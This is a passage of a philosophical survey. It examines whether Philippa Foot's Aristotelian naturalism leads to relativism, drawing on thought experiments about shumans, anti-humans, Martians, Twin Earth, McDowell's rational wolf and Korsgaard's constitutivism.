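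In *Getting On in a Varied World*, Andreou (2006) develops the worry using the example of a moth that produces two broods of caterpillars a year. The spring brood eat catkins, the drooping flowers of the oak, and grow knobbly and wrinkled like them. By summer the catkins have gone, so the second brood eat oak leaves and come to look like twigs. What a caterpillar eats in its first three days determines which form it takes, and neither form is a defective version of the other.

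Andreou then imagines "shumans", two-legged mammals that grow up just or unjust according to cues in early life. The species needs this flexibility to survive, so neither type is defective. She suggests that human injustice may be similar. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who describes the caterpillars, has proposed that the traits of a sociopath may be a sound response to certain conditions in infancy. Andreou does not claim that Hrdy is right, but she objects that Foot ignores the possibility in her argument. Aristotle made the same sort of mistake about bodies when he assumed a single proper human form and concluded that women were defective men.

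Andreou also considers the possibility that one sound individual is sometimes just and sometimes unjust. A mother bird may bravely drive a predator from her nest and then do nothing while an older chick kills the youngest. Birds that try to rear every chick do not always raise the most, so this is not a failure of mothering. As evidence that people vary in a similar way, Andreou cites an experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. Of the people who had just found a dime in a public telephone, 87.5 per cent helped a stranger who dropped some papers, against 4 per cent of the others. A later attempt to repeat the experiment found no such effect, but we know from everyday experience that people are kinder on some days than on others.

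Variation alone would not be a problem for Foot's view, because defects can be common. Andreou therefore needs cases where the bad behaviour helps survival or reproduction. Her main example is Hrdy's account of parents who kill or neglect infants of one sex. Where sons and daughters are likely to leave very different numbers of descendants, parents leave more descendants by giving more care to the sex likely to have more. Andreou calls this strategy naturally sound, though often immoral.

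Millum reaches a related conclusion by thinking about cooperation. Deer could be faster than they are, but extra speed would leave them with less stored energy or make them take longer to mature, so selection favors an optimum. Honesty involves trade-offs too. Someone who never keeps promises soon has no partners, while someone who always keeps them gets exploited and misses what he could have gained by breaking a few unnoticed. If selection sets the standard, a well-functioning human being keeps promises to friends and business partners but may break them to strangers he will never meet again. Being kind to strangers or failing to take advantage of the vulnerable would then be grounds for moral criticism. Millum finds this absurd and concludes that moral goodness is not the same as functioning well. Levy (2009) similarly allows that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but denies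 that it can support a more or less traditional set of virtues.

Only some of these arguments lead to relativism. If there are just and unjust types, as among the shumans, two neighbours could fall under different ultimate standards. In Millum's argument, as in Andreou's comparison with the birds, everyone falls under the same standard, and the problem is that this standard is partly vicious.

Foot's defenders usually reply that natural-history judgements do not come from data about how a population varies, so such data cannot refute them. Woodcock thinks this reply risks making the account of human nature too indeterminate to tell us much. The blog post *Aristotelian Naturalism and Post-Darwinian Biology (3)* (2016) gives a more substantial answer. Human beings differ greatly in their goals and desires, but they share certain basic needs and the capacity to guide their actions by practical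 reasons. The cheat has that capacity as much as the cooperator does. If the two have made the same promise, they face the same question, whether having promised is a reason to act, and they can argue about it, whereas a caterpillar that looks like a twig and one that looks like a catkin have no question to disagree about. The cheat also depends on other people taking promises seriously, just as the wolf that eats without hunting depends on the wolves that hunt.

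This answer can also deal with Hrdy's sociopath, because a response may be useful in bad conditions and still be a defect. A child who goes hungry for years may be more likely to survive if it grows slowly, but a doctor will still call it stunted.

Andreou could object that sight is a shared capacity too. She imagines an insect species in which some individuals see well at a distance and others close up, and both kinds of eye are sound. Perhaps practical reason also has more than one sound form. Cheats and cooperators argue with each other, which counts against this, but their arguing shows only that they believe there is a single right answer. The defenders' answer also raises a problem about anti-humans, who can reason and could join an argument about promises. Anyone who says that reason puts the cheat and the cooperator under one standard has to explain why it does not also put human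 beings and anti-humans under one standard. The natural explanation is that the cheat shares human needs as well as human reason.

### Harman's aliens

Harman had used a seemingly similar example in 1975, in an essay that appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). Intelligent beings from space land on Earth. They have no concern for human life or happiness, and the fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. We would resist them and think of them as terrible enemies.

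Harman gives the same verdict on a human being. A contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, raised to honour the "family" and despise everyone else, is assigned to kill a bank manager. If we told him that he ought not to do it, he would only laugh. We can call him a criminal and say that such killings are terrible. But Harman thinks that "he ought not to" implies that the man has a reason to refrain, and that he has none. On Harman's view, such judgements make sense only in relation to an agreement, often unspoken, that the agent shares. Similarly, calling a dog large makes sense only in relation to some class of dogs, such as chihuahuas.

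For Harman, then, the space beings are beyond our moral demands because of their attitudes, not their species. If one of them came to share our intentions towards each other, our morality would apply to it, while the gangster remains outside although he is human. Foot, by contrast, holds that the gangster is a human being with a defective will, who has a reason to spare the bank manager whether he cares or not. A visitor from space who admired human kindness would, on her view, still have to live by the standard of its own kind. As Woodcock notes, someone can hold that morality varies between species without accepting Harman's claim that it depends on what motivates the agent.

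The disagreement stems from Harman's assumption that reasons for acting come from a person's goals, desires and intentions, and that being rational is not enough to supply them. He describes this as something like Aristotle's or David Hume's approach, in contrast to Kant's. Foot took a similar view in 1972, before she changed her mind.

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes his students' responses to a version of the story in which invulnerable Martians arrive. The Martians do not care about human beings and have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming them. Some students say it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Others say it would be wrong, then take it back when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. But some object that they thought he meant only that the Martians had no self-interested reason, and that they cannot see how the Martians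 could lack a moral one. Harman takes this response as strong evidence that a student is not a relativist.

A critic of Aristotle will probably side with the students who protest. If a child's pain is a reason for any rational being, it is a reason for an anti-human. But the critic has to establish more than Harman, who needs only creatures that happen not to care, because he thinks reasons depend on such attitudes. For the critic's argument, the anti-humans must be cruel *by nature*, so that a merciful one would be defective. A gangster's indifference is no evidence that a rational species like that is possible.

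### Which step to deny

Someone who rejects step 1, that a creature's good depends on its kind, gives up the view that the argument attacks. Making the good depend on the individual instead, as McMahan does for misfortune, would not help, because a single person who flourished by cruelty would then be enough to raise the objection, without an imagined species.

According to step 2, no standard applies to rational creatures apart from the ends of their kind. On Baker's reading, Aristotle denies this because he thinks some virtues are absolutely good. Those who believe that God's goodness is a standard for every kind also deny it. The blogger adds that if goodness is based in God's nature, no species could have murder among its ends, which would make step 3 false as well.

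Other Aristotelians reject step 3 without mentioning God. They argue that the virtues follow from being a rational animal, so no rational species could have vicious ends, even if some animals without reason live well by killing.

Anyone who accepts that an anti-human would do nothing wrong by its own standard should deny step 6, the claim that some acts are wrong for every possible rational being. Thompson comes close to this position when he discusses Martians, and Woodcock argues that it leads Foot's followers into a trilemma.

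## Accepting that other rational kinds may have other virtues

An Aristotelian can accept anti-humans into the theory by denying step 6 of the argument. They can then say that torture is wrong for every human being, but that an anti-human who tortures may still be acting well as an anti-human. Thompson comes close to this position when he compares reasons with eyesight. An animal that cannot tell two colours apart may have good eyes, because different species need to see different things. Nobody knows what good eyesight would be in a Martian, if Martians have eyes, and Thompson thinks we know just as little about what would count as a reason for a Martian to act. "The mind goes blank at the approach of the question," he writes.

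Anscombe, Foot and Hursthouse all reject Callicles' view that being just stunts a human being. But Thompson thinks they should grant that this view might be exactly right about Martians, and perhaps "confess to immoralism about the Martians". His Martians are less shocking than the anti-humans. They use concepts and make objective judgements, as we do, but justice plays no part in how they live. However, if the theory allows for these Martians, it is hard to see how it would rule out the anti-humans.

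### Why someone might accept this

Foot judges a person's will and reasoning as she judges an oak's roots, by what the kind needs. Someone who accepts kind-relative standards for roots, teeth and eyes but insists on one standard of reasoning for every kind has to explain the exception. Foot imagined rational beings who could not think calmly about their own future. It might make sense for them to pair up and make each other's long-term decisions, although a human adult who handed over those decisions would be foolish. Few people find that example disturbing. But a critic can reply that both kinds are following one principle, that creatures should provide for their future by whatever means they can manage. No such principle connects human kindness with another kind's torture of humans. The example shows that sensible conduct varies with the kind, but not that the most basic principles do.

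A better argument starts from the evidence people have for their moral beliefs, because everything we know about cruelty comes from human life. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, suggests that after the twentieth century it is something like an established fact that anyone who thought it a good idea to kill another human being for a beautiful purpose was wrong. Nobody has comparable experience of Martians, only intuitions about science fiction, and he finds such cases very difficult to think about at all. So a person might be completely certain that no human being should torture a child and, on reflection, much less certain that the same holds for creatures with different emotions and needs. The argument is more persuasive about Martians who have no use for justice than about anti-humans who torture human children, since we know very well what torture does to the child.

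Even if other kinds of rational creature have other virtues, part of Foot's theory could still hold for all of them. Thompson divides the theory into a formal part and a substantive part. The formal part is an analysis of what it is to have a reason. A creature has the reasons it would take into account if it were reasoning well, and it reasons well if it meets the standard of its life form. If this analysis is correct, it is correct for thinking creatures anywhere. The substantive part is the claim that justice, prudence and the other familiar virtues are virtues in human beings. Someone could accept the formal part but hold that prudence is the only basic human virtue. Thompson thinks Foot would be right to reject that view of humans, but he sees no reason why it could not be true of some other intelligent species.

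### Why its defenders deny that it is relativism

The human girl raised by anti-humans does wrong when she tortures, however much they praise her. A whole country that came to admire cruelty to prisoners would also do wrong by practicing it. A Martian who understood human beings would agree, even if Martians did no wrong in treating their own prisoners that way.

In *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Freiman imagines that evolution has given the inhabitants of another planet unlimited sympathy, making them like rational worker ants. They do not favour their own kin and are indifferent to their own lives and pleasure. Freiman accepts that impersonal benevolence would be part of what makes them good, and Hursthouse could agree, although she doubts it is a virtue in humans. Freiman thinks this kind of relativism is no more objectionable than the fact that a good lion and a good elephant have different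 features.

The examples of lions and elephants show that judgements about each kind can be plainly true or false. The view is still relativism about agents, and its defenders may as well admit it. But it does not let a majority make persecution right by approving of it, or leave us unable to tell the Nazis that they were mistaken. These are the consequences people usually fear from relativism. Any remaining worry concerns creatures of different kinds.

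### Exact duplicates

Philosophers widely assume that moral properties *supervene* on natural ones, meaning that two people who are alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. On a stronger, local version, two creatures have the same moral qualities if they and the surroundings that affect them are alike in every natural respect, whatever is true of the rest of the universe.

Thompson's view conflicts with the local version. He discusses Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours that developed independently. The anatomy textbooks there may say the same things as ours, but the inhabitants are "twin humans" with their own life form, because in nature, as far as we know, life forms are passed on by reproduction, and the two lines have never met. The difference matters little here, since the same acts are bad by two standards with the same content. But Thompson also imagines an Arctic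 plant and a Brazilian one whose seeds happen to be physically identical, though the plants grow differently in their own climates. He holds that the seeds would still need different descriptions. He also considers a double of himself that lightning creates by chance out of swamp muck. It has no ancestors and so no life form, and he concludes that it would be "a mere congeries of physical particles", not a living thing.

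Suppose that, by chance, an anti-human couple have a child who is cell for cell the same as a human child, and that the two children grow up among human beings in matching villages. Both become gentle. By the standards of their kinds, the human child is good and the anti-human child is defective, though nobody could find any difference between the children or between the villages.

Ancestry can matter to what something is. Thompson describes Captain Cook landing on an island where the people speak a language that developed independently but happens to be identical to English. Cook asks where he can get a shave, follows the answer and gets one. Thompson denies that this was a conversation, because the two languages only sound the same. Likewise, a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money. But these examples concern what a thing counts as. Whether pity is a defect in someone seems to depend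 on what the pity responds to and leads to, and the duplicates do not differ in either respect.

Foot worried about a related case in a notebook from 2006. She imagined Martians who become so nervous when they think about the distant future that it is reasonable for them to avoid the thought and keep smoking. One Martian is born with a more human mind and can think calmly about his old age. It seems he would do better to give up smoking, although Martians do not live like that. Foot asked herself whether admitting this would mean giving up her view that good reasoning depends on the species, and she reached no clear answer. She could have judged each individual by its own powers, as McMahan does when he judges the chimpanzee's misfortune, but then a human being born without pity could ask for his own standard too.

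### Whether a human and an anti-human disagree

Horgan and Timmons adapted Moral Twin Earth from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which the liquid that Twin Earthlings call "water" has a different chemical composition from ours. Once a visitor learns this, there is nothing left to argue about, because the two peoples were talking about different liquids. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less strongly than we do. In the story, their use of "right" depends on duties, while ours depends on consequences. Horgan and Timmons expect the two peoples to keep arguing even after they learn this.

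In his reply, Freiman compares the two peoples to teams of zoologists who disagree about whether good lions have sharp claws. He argues that the nature of lions settles which team is mistaken, and that human nature settles the moral question in the same way. *Moral Twin Earth Strikes Back* (2025) objects that this works only if the meaning of "good human being" includes functioning in a characteristically human way, and that for ordinary speakers it does not. For example, a utilitarian who says that good people maximize happiness may be wrong, but she does not seem to be misusing English.

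The second objection is a dilemma about what "characteristic human functioning" means. If we describe it neutrally, as an observer might, the phrase "good human" will apply to the wrong people. If we build our ethical views into the description, the original problem returns, since people on Moral Twin Earth could build in theirs. The second half of the dilemma also applies to Foot's defenders, because they say that people need practical wisdom to know what a good human life is like. They can answer that two groups may reason about the same life form and one may reason badly, but they have to explain what makes its reasoning bad.

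Freiman's reply does not apply to anti-humans, because their nature differs from ours. Thompson thinks the concept *human* works rather like the word "I", which refers to whoever is using it. On his account, "human" refers to the life form that makes the speaker's own thinking possible, so Martians might use the same concept to think about Martians. If a person says that one must never torture, and an anti-human says that one may, each is then making a claim about its own kind, and both claims could be true.

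A human and an anti-human would still have plenty to argue about. Either could be wrong about the facts, or about what its own form requires, as Foot thinks Callicles is wrong about ours. A person might therefore try to persuade an anti-human that it had misunderstood its own nature. They would also be in conflict over what happens to the child. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, argue that moral disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for analytic naturalism, a family of theories on which moral terms can be defined in natural terms. Even so, if the anti-human has understood its own nature correctly, people who tell it "You must not do that" are giving it an order or expressing a wish, though most of them would think they were telling it something true.

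### Whether they can wrong each other

A person can do wrong without wronging anybody. Thompson gives the example of a lie told in answer to an unjustly prying question. The liar may be ashamed, but the person who pried has no grounds for complaint. But if you kill a woman, Sylvia, to give her organs to five dying patients, you wrong Sylvia herself. You owed it to her not to kill her, and she had a right against you. Thompson compares the two of you to the opposite poles of an electrical apparatus, with a current passing between them.

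He argues that matching beliefs are not enough to put two parties in this relation. He imagines two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, whose laws of contract happen to be identical. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet and go through the ceremony for making a contract. Each thinks they have made one, but Thompson thinks they have not, because each is relying on a different system of law and the systems match only by accident. For one party to have a right against another, their ideas about that right must have a common source.

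Lombards have legal rights against one another because they share Lombard law. Hume based moral rights on shared customs, but this would leave us free to kill outsiders for a good enough cause, which Thompson thinks no just person could accept. An Aristotelian can base them on the human life form instead. If people naturally come to see one another as having rights, then it is no accident when two strangers agree that they do. This account covers every living human, including infants who cannot yet think about rights. It excludes Martians and even the humanlike beings of a Twin Earth, whose moral thoughts might match ours word for word.

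On this view, a human being and a Martian who met for the first time could not wrong each other. We might have a rule against killing any reasonable creature, but Thompson compares the Martian under such a rule to a rare bird under a conservation law. Someone who killed the Martian would do wrong, but would not be wronging the Martian.

Thompson suggests some replies on behalf of the Aristotelian, though he doubts that any is completely satisfying. Humans and Martians could later develop shared practices, which might create rights between them. Until then, virtues other than justice might restrain us, since a person who tortured a Martian would be cruel. This may settle how we should behave, but it doesn't account for the Martian's own complaint against the torturer. These replies help even less when an anti-human tortures a human child. On this view, the torturer does not wrong the child,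 and by its own standard it does nothing wrong at all. This is the hardest consequence of the view to accept, because most people are far surer that the child has a complaint than they are of any theory about kinds.

Kant's account extends rights to every creature that reasons about what to do. Thompson thinks that Kant's, Hume's and Aristotle's accounts each face an objection that can easily seem decisive, and he does not claim to have solved the problem.

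### Mutants, aliens and the Great Red Dragon

If so much depends on a creature's kind, defenders need a way to say who belongs to it. Woodcock uses three cases to argue that they cannot do this and also keep their answers to other critics.

Meerkats call out to warn each other of predators, but the first to do this were unlike the rest of their species. If the standard comes from what was typical at the time, they were defective, although calling later became part of how meerkats live. An ancestor of ours with an unusual capacity for sympathy would have been defective too. Foot seems willing to tie the standard to a particular period, but Woodcock finds it odd to call such useful mutations defects. He thinks her defenders do better to say that people bring an idea of a life form to what they observe, and can revise it, rather than simply reading it off the existing population. An emu with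 small wings looks defective until we start to think of emus as flightless birds.

The second case is that of Martians or elves who closely resemble us. It seems strange that a theory about practical reason has no advice for them. Defenders could say that the same norms bind all rational agents, but Woodcock thinks this would turn their theory into Kantian ethics with an unnecessary story about human nature attached. The better reply is that each kind has its own norms, and kinds with similar ways of life will probably have similar ones. Creatures that bring up helpless young and depend on each other's word would presumably need something like kindness and honesty.

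This reply makes it likely that many of the aliens we can imagine would be tolerable neighbours. It does not help with the anti-humans, because the critic has described them as lacking the overlap, and Woodcock concedes that some alien species might be vicious. If Thompson is correct, overlap would not restore rights between kinds either, because the two kinds would be acting on different principles with the same content.

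The third case comes from Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981). Francis Dolarhyde, a serial murderer, believes he is turning into the dragon in a painting by William Blake. He says he began as a man but has become something more, and that his victims matter no more than slugs. Aristotelians will say he is a deluded human being, but Woodcock asks what justifies this claim. The three cases produce a trilemma.

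- If defenders rely on ordinary biological criteria for what is characteristic of a species, they have to call the useful mutants defective.
- If they appeal to rational agency as such, they become Kantians.
- If they say that people interpret their own life form, and that each kind has its own norms, then someone like Dolarhyde can interpret himself as a new kind and escape the norms for human beings.

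Woodcock thinks defenders can avoid the first two results, but only by making claims that lead to the third. Defenders could accept this third result and say that morality binds only those who identify with the human species. That would hardly have satisfied Foot, given what she wanted to say about the Nazis.

The third result seems avoidable, because deciding which kind a creature belongs to is different from deciding what makes a good member of that kind. People may need moral reflection to work out what the human form requires, but not to find out that Dolarhyde had human parents. Thompson's comparison with "I" also counts against Dolarhyde. A man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I". Similarly, when Dolarhyde thinks about his own kind, he is thinking about the human kind, whatever he believes it to be.

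Descent does not always determine which kind a creature belongs to. If human beings slowly evolved into anti-humans, every child would seem to belong to the same kind as its parents, yet at some stage cruelty would have stopped being a defect. Biologists can accept that there is no sharp boundary between species, but it is harder to accept that for many generations there might be no answer to whether a torturer was acting badly.

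### The human point of view

Someone who accepts that there is no standard above the kinds may still feel that judging anti-humans from a merely human standpoint is biased. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defends that standpoint, though he did not think human nature could supply the kind of ethics Foot wanted. Some people feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large and takes no notice of it. Williams thinks they confuse failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, human activities cannot be trivial from it either. They still matter to us, and people who rush to save someone from a burning building because she is a human being need not believe that human beings matter more to the universe.

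Peter Singer, the utilitarian, regards this preference for human beings as a prejudice comparable to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves always needed some further claim, such as one about intelligence, and that these claims were false and helped sustain the racist system. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. He thinks it expresses loyalty to one's own species, an ethical idea that people already have. They have never needed to spell it out, because no other animal on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

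Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, while others would organize to defend humanity. The aliens might then conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Someone who accepts only principles that hold for all rational beings might have to agree, and could not be sure that any reluctance was more than self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

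By his argument, people could resist invaders without first proving that the invaders were in the wrong. If aliens proposed to eat us, he says, it would be crazy to debate their right to do it. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. People who accept that anti-humans have virtues of their own can say the same of an anti-human that attacks them.

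Loyalty to our species is less useful if the anti-humans torture only each other. Williams counts sympathy for other creatures as part of being humane, so a person might well want to rescue an anti-human child. But he also thinks there is something crazy about the idea that people should try to stop wild animals from hurting one another. He would treat the two cases differently, because he says that the only moral question about other animals, who cannot argue with us, is how we should treat them, and that creatures who can answer back raise a new sort of question. The anti-human child could ask us for help and explain why we should give it. If what it said gave us a reason to act, it would be odd to claim that saying the same thing to its torturers gave them no reason to stop.

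## Whether reason gives every rational kind the same virtues

An anti-human that can understand a child's plea for help can also ask itself whether to go on hurting the child. Some Aristotelians think this ability makes the story of the anti-humans incoherent. *Aristotelian Relativism*, the blog post that introduced the anti-humans, favors this reply over accepting them. It argues that Aristotle derived the virtues from our being rational and not from the rest of our biology, so the same traits must be virtues for every rational animal. A lion may flourish by killing cubs, but a rational animal that flourished by murder would be a contradiction, like a four-sided triangle.

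### From being rational to being just

The reply has the following steps.

1. An anti-human is a rational animal. It acts for reasons and can ask whether they are good ones.
2. A rational animal does well by exercising its reason well.
3. Nobody who murders or tortures is exercising reason well, because reasoning well about how to act includes being just.
4. So no rational animal does well by murder or torture.
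5. So there could not be a rational kind whose members fulfil their natural ends in that way.

The critic's own description of the anti-humans makes step 1 true, and step 2 extends the conclusion of the function argument from human beings to every rational animal. The argument depends mainly on step 3, because having the ability to reason does not settle what using it well involves. An anti-human could plan years ahead, weigh evidence fairly, resist temptation and learn from its mistakes, all in order to torture more effectively. If it ruined its health through carelessness, we could say what had gone wrong with its reasoning, but it is harder to say what mistake it makes when it hurts a child.

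Consistency does not obviously settle the question. According to Moral Apologetics, the British philosopher R. M. Hare, John Hare's father, agreed with Sidgwick that rationality alone does not require people to universalize, which means judging their own case as they would judge anyone else's.

The best support for step 3 comes from the American philosopher Warren Quinn, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on Foot. If being rational were only a matter of satisfying one's desires efficiently, whatever they were, a cruel person would be rationally required to be cruel efficiently. But people think of practical reason as a sort of master virtue, and it is hard to see why anyone should admire such a shameless ability. Foot concluded that we should derive our standards of rationality from our standards for a good will, not the reverse.

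But Foot meant a human good will. Because she made the standard for good reasoning depend on the species, she could not infer from "torture is irrational in us" that "torture is irrational in any creature that reasons". The second claim requires a standard that does not depend on the species.

The word "impossible" in the reply could also mislead, because nothing in the five steps prevents evolution from producing creatures that reason and take an inborn delight in torture. The reply implies only that this delight would be a defect, even if every member of the species had it. Groll and Lott's Chernobyl birds would also be defective even if every bird were stunted, but radiation damaged them, whereas nothing has damaged the anti-humans. So if all the anti-humans are defective, the standard they fail to meet does not come from their own kind.

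### The wolf that can ask why

John McDowell raised a problem for any appeal to natural ends in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), an essay for a volume in Foot's honour. On Foot's view, a free-riding wolf is defective, and so, as Levy notes, is a honeybee that does not dance. McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It notices that it could hang back while the others bring down an elk and still get its share of the meat, and it asks why it should help. If told that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and reply that the others hunt successfully without it.

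The difficulty is partly logical. The fact that human beings have 32 teeth does not imply that a particular person has 32, and the fact that wolves need something does not imply that this particular wolf needs it. The difficulty also concerns deliberation. Before the wolf could reason, its nature moved it to hunt without requiring its agreement. Now hunting with the pack is one of several things it could do, and it can consider the fact that hunting comes naturally to wolves when it decides. McDowell's point is that facts about wolves no longer settle the question for it, not that it should stay behind.

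Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, thinks that McDowell's objections clarify Foot's view without refuting it. He draws a comparison with smoking, where the luck of those smokers who live long and healthy lives does not make the advice against smoking any worse. But he allows that we would make an exception to the general judgement if a smoker's long life were due to a rare gene. The comparison therefore helps Foot against a wolf that merely hopes to get away with idleness, but helps less against a wolf that is unusually good at getting away with it, or a liar with a gift for never being caught.

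The same reasoning weakens the charge of relativism. The critic assumed that a rational creature acts well if it acts as a good member of its kind would. But if the needs of wolves cannot settle what a rational wolf should do, the natural ends of anti-humans cannot settle what an anti-human should do either. It too can notice what comes naturally to its kind and ask why it should do that. "Torturing is how we live" would justify its conduct no better than "wolves hunt in packs" would justify the wolf's. McDowell's example does not show, however, that the anti-human would find a good reason to stop torturing.

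McDowell thinks people find the answers through upbringing. A good upbringing gives them a "second nature", a settled way of feeling and judging that lets them recognize reasons they would otherwise miss. They can criticize what they have learned, but only from within, like Hursthouse's sailors repairing their ship at sea. Anti-humans also bring up their young, so we could not tell from this alone whose upbringing helps them recognize reasons and whose prevents it.

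Hendley suggests that McDowell therefore needs something like Foot's naturalism. People can criticize the rules of a game from within too. In the Super Bowl of 2009, an Arizona player ran most of the length of the field out of bounds and then tackled a Pittsburgh player, and Pittsburgh's fans complained about the rule that allowed it. But American football could have had different rules, and nobody has to play it. Ethics is not like that, partly because people need honesty and justice to live well. On this view, human needs show that ethical questions are not merely about local customs, though they don't decide each question for a person who is deliberating.

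### What acting commits an agent to

Korsgaard, following Kant, gives the rational wolf an answer that does not depend on its being a wolf. She sets it out in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009).

A creature that reasons can notice an urge, such as the urge to chase a hare, and ask whether to act on it. Korsgaard thinks it has to decide by some principle, because if its strongest urge simply caused the chase, the chase would happen in the creature and would not be its own action. The principle must also apply beyond the present moment, since a creature that dropped every decision when the next urge came would not really have decided anything. By choosing on principle, the creature makes itself a single agent. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution, and she argues that it commits the creature to Kant's rule of acting only on principles that it could will as laws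 for everyone.

She then extends the argument from the agent to other people. A creature that treats its own choices as a source of reasons has to value its power to choose. But she holds that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so the creature cannot value that power in itself and disregard it in others. Someone who understands the words "stop, you're hurting me" cannot hear them as mere noise. Since the argument does not depend on human needs, it would apply equally to wolves, Martians and anti-humans.

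An anti-human could accept much of Korsgaard's argument. It might act on the principle that the strong may torture the weak, stick to that principle for life, and agree that a stronger anti-human may torture it. R. M. Hare described a Nazi so fanatical that he would accept being killed if he turned out to be Jewish. Such people are rare, but they are not inconsistent. The anti-human also understands the child's cry as a plea to stop, rather than mere noise, and enjoys itself all the more. To show that it has made a mistake, Korsgaard has to show that understanding another creature's reason means having that reason oneself. Critics of her argument most often reject this step.

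Some evidence also suggests that concern for others does not come from reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2015) in which rats opened a door to free a distressed companion from a compartment of water. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned to do this faster, and rats given a choice between freeing the companion and reaching food tended to free the companion first. Researchers disagree about whether the rats were sympathetic, and some philosophers, including Korsgaard, think that morality sharply separates human beings from other animals. But if a rat can care about another rat without reflecting on principles, it is at least easier to imagine a rational creature that lacks such concern.

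David Enoch has a more general objection, which would apply even if every step of Korsgaard's argument succeeded. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he compares agency to chess. The rule that bishops move diagonally matters only to someone who has a reason to play chess, and Enoch argues that the aims required of agents likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. He imagines someone who accepts that an agent must aim at self-constitution and replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but does not have that aim. It can accept that what it does isn't action in Korsgaard's sense and still ask why it should be an agent, and no rule that applies only to agents could give it a reason.

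Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that the comparison with chess fails. By agency he means the capacity to shape one's actions in response to reasons, and to ask for and give reasons. A chess player can leave the board and consider whether chess is worth playing, but nobody can stop responding to reasons in order to consider whether there is a reason to respond to them. Even someone deciding whether to commit suicide must keep weighing reasons until the decision is carried out. Ferrero does not deny that some things can be indifferent to agency, such as people who are asleep and the many animals that never reason. But these creatures do not ask why they should be agents, and a shmagent that does ask is already exercising the agency it claims not to care about.

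The reply seems right about the shmagent, but it does little to answer the anti-human, which does act for reasons and will explain them if asked. On Ferrero's account, nobody can escape caring about reasons of some sort, but he leaves open whether particular moral principles follow from this. Korsgaard needs agents to care about principles that everyone could share. An anti-human could therefore ask her a version of Enoch's question. It could admit that it cannot help reasoning, but ask why it should reason from principles that everyone could share.

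### Why be a good human being?

Aristotelians face a similar question, which Lott takes up in "Why Be a Good Human Being?" (2014). A person might accept that moral virtue is natural goodness in human beings and still ask why he should care about being a good specimen, just as he might not care whether he has a good singing voice.

Lott's answer depends on the claim that what makes a human being good in this sense is acting and reasoning well, not sound teeth or a long life. So a person who asks why he should be a good human being is asking why he should do what he has good reason to do. Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, quotes Foot's remark that this is to ask for a reason "where reasons must a priori come to an end".

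Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, add that the question rests on a misreading. They argue that Foot believes in no obligation to be a good human being, though critics often suppose that she derives all other obligations from it. A person who keeps a promise normally does so because she promised, not because she wants to be a good example of her species. The facts about human life explain why having promised is a reason, but they are not a further reason that she has to consider.

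The dissertation *Normativity, Human Nature and Practical Reason* argues that Aristotelians still need to explain how judgements of natural goodness could give people reasons to act. Judging that an oak has poor roots evaluates the oak but gives nobody a reason to do anything, and judging people by their natural goodness may likewise evaluate them without giving them reasons. The dissertation's proposed explanation connects a creature's reasons with the final ends of its kind, so it makes reasons relative to species again.

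Lott's answer also has a problem. It succeeds because it identifies being a good human being with reasoning well, but then the word "human" may add nothing. We could tell the rational wolf to reason well too, without knowing what wolves eat. If natural ends don't help determine what good reasoning is, the Aristotelian has either become a Kantian, as Woodcock warned, or is left with the empty advice to do whatever reason recommends.

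According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Foot's defenders can reply that human nature determines what it is to reason well, since nobody who ignores what human beings need is being practically rational. As Lott puts it, nature is normative for our reasoning and not directly for our actions. Babies need years of care, which does not require any particular person to have a baby or look after one, but a person who planned a community and forgot this need would be reasoning badly. Fisher (2016), in *Natural and Ethical Normativity*, makes the related criticism that Korsgaard ignores the continuing relevance of natural norms in human life. In Fisher's view, people add to those norms and transform them by shaping themselves, but do not replace them.

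This gives natural ends a role, but it also means that good reasoning will differ between kinds with different needs. How far it will differ depends on which problems each kind has to reason about, so nobody can work it out by thinking about reason in general.

### Nussbaum's spheres of life

Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, offers a way to sort out these problems, although she was writing about human cultures, not other species. She wanted to correct the impression that virtue ethics leads to relativism. She named MacIntyre, Williams and even Foot among the philosophers who had connected the two, but granted that none of them clearly endorsed relativism. If each society has its own list of virtues, Aristotle may seem to have merely listed the qualities that Greek gentlemen admired.

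Nussbaum replies that Aristotle begins with spheres of life in which nearly everyone has to act somehow, rather than with admired qualities, and asks what it is to act well in each. Courage concerns the fear of serious harm, especially death. Moderation concerns bodily appetites, and justice the sharing out of limited resources. Other spheres include handling one's own property, anger at slights, truthfulness and playful company. Aristotle says that several of his virtues have no name in Greek, which would be odd if he were only reporting what Greeks praised.

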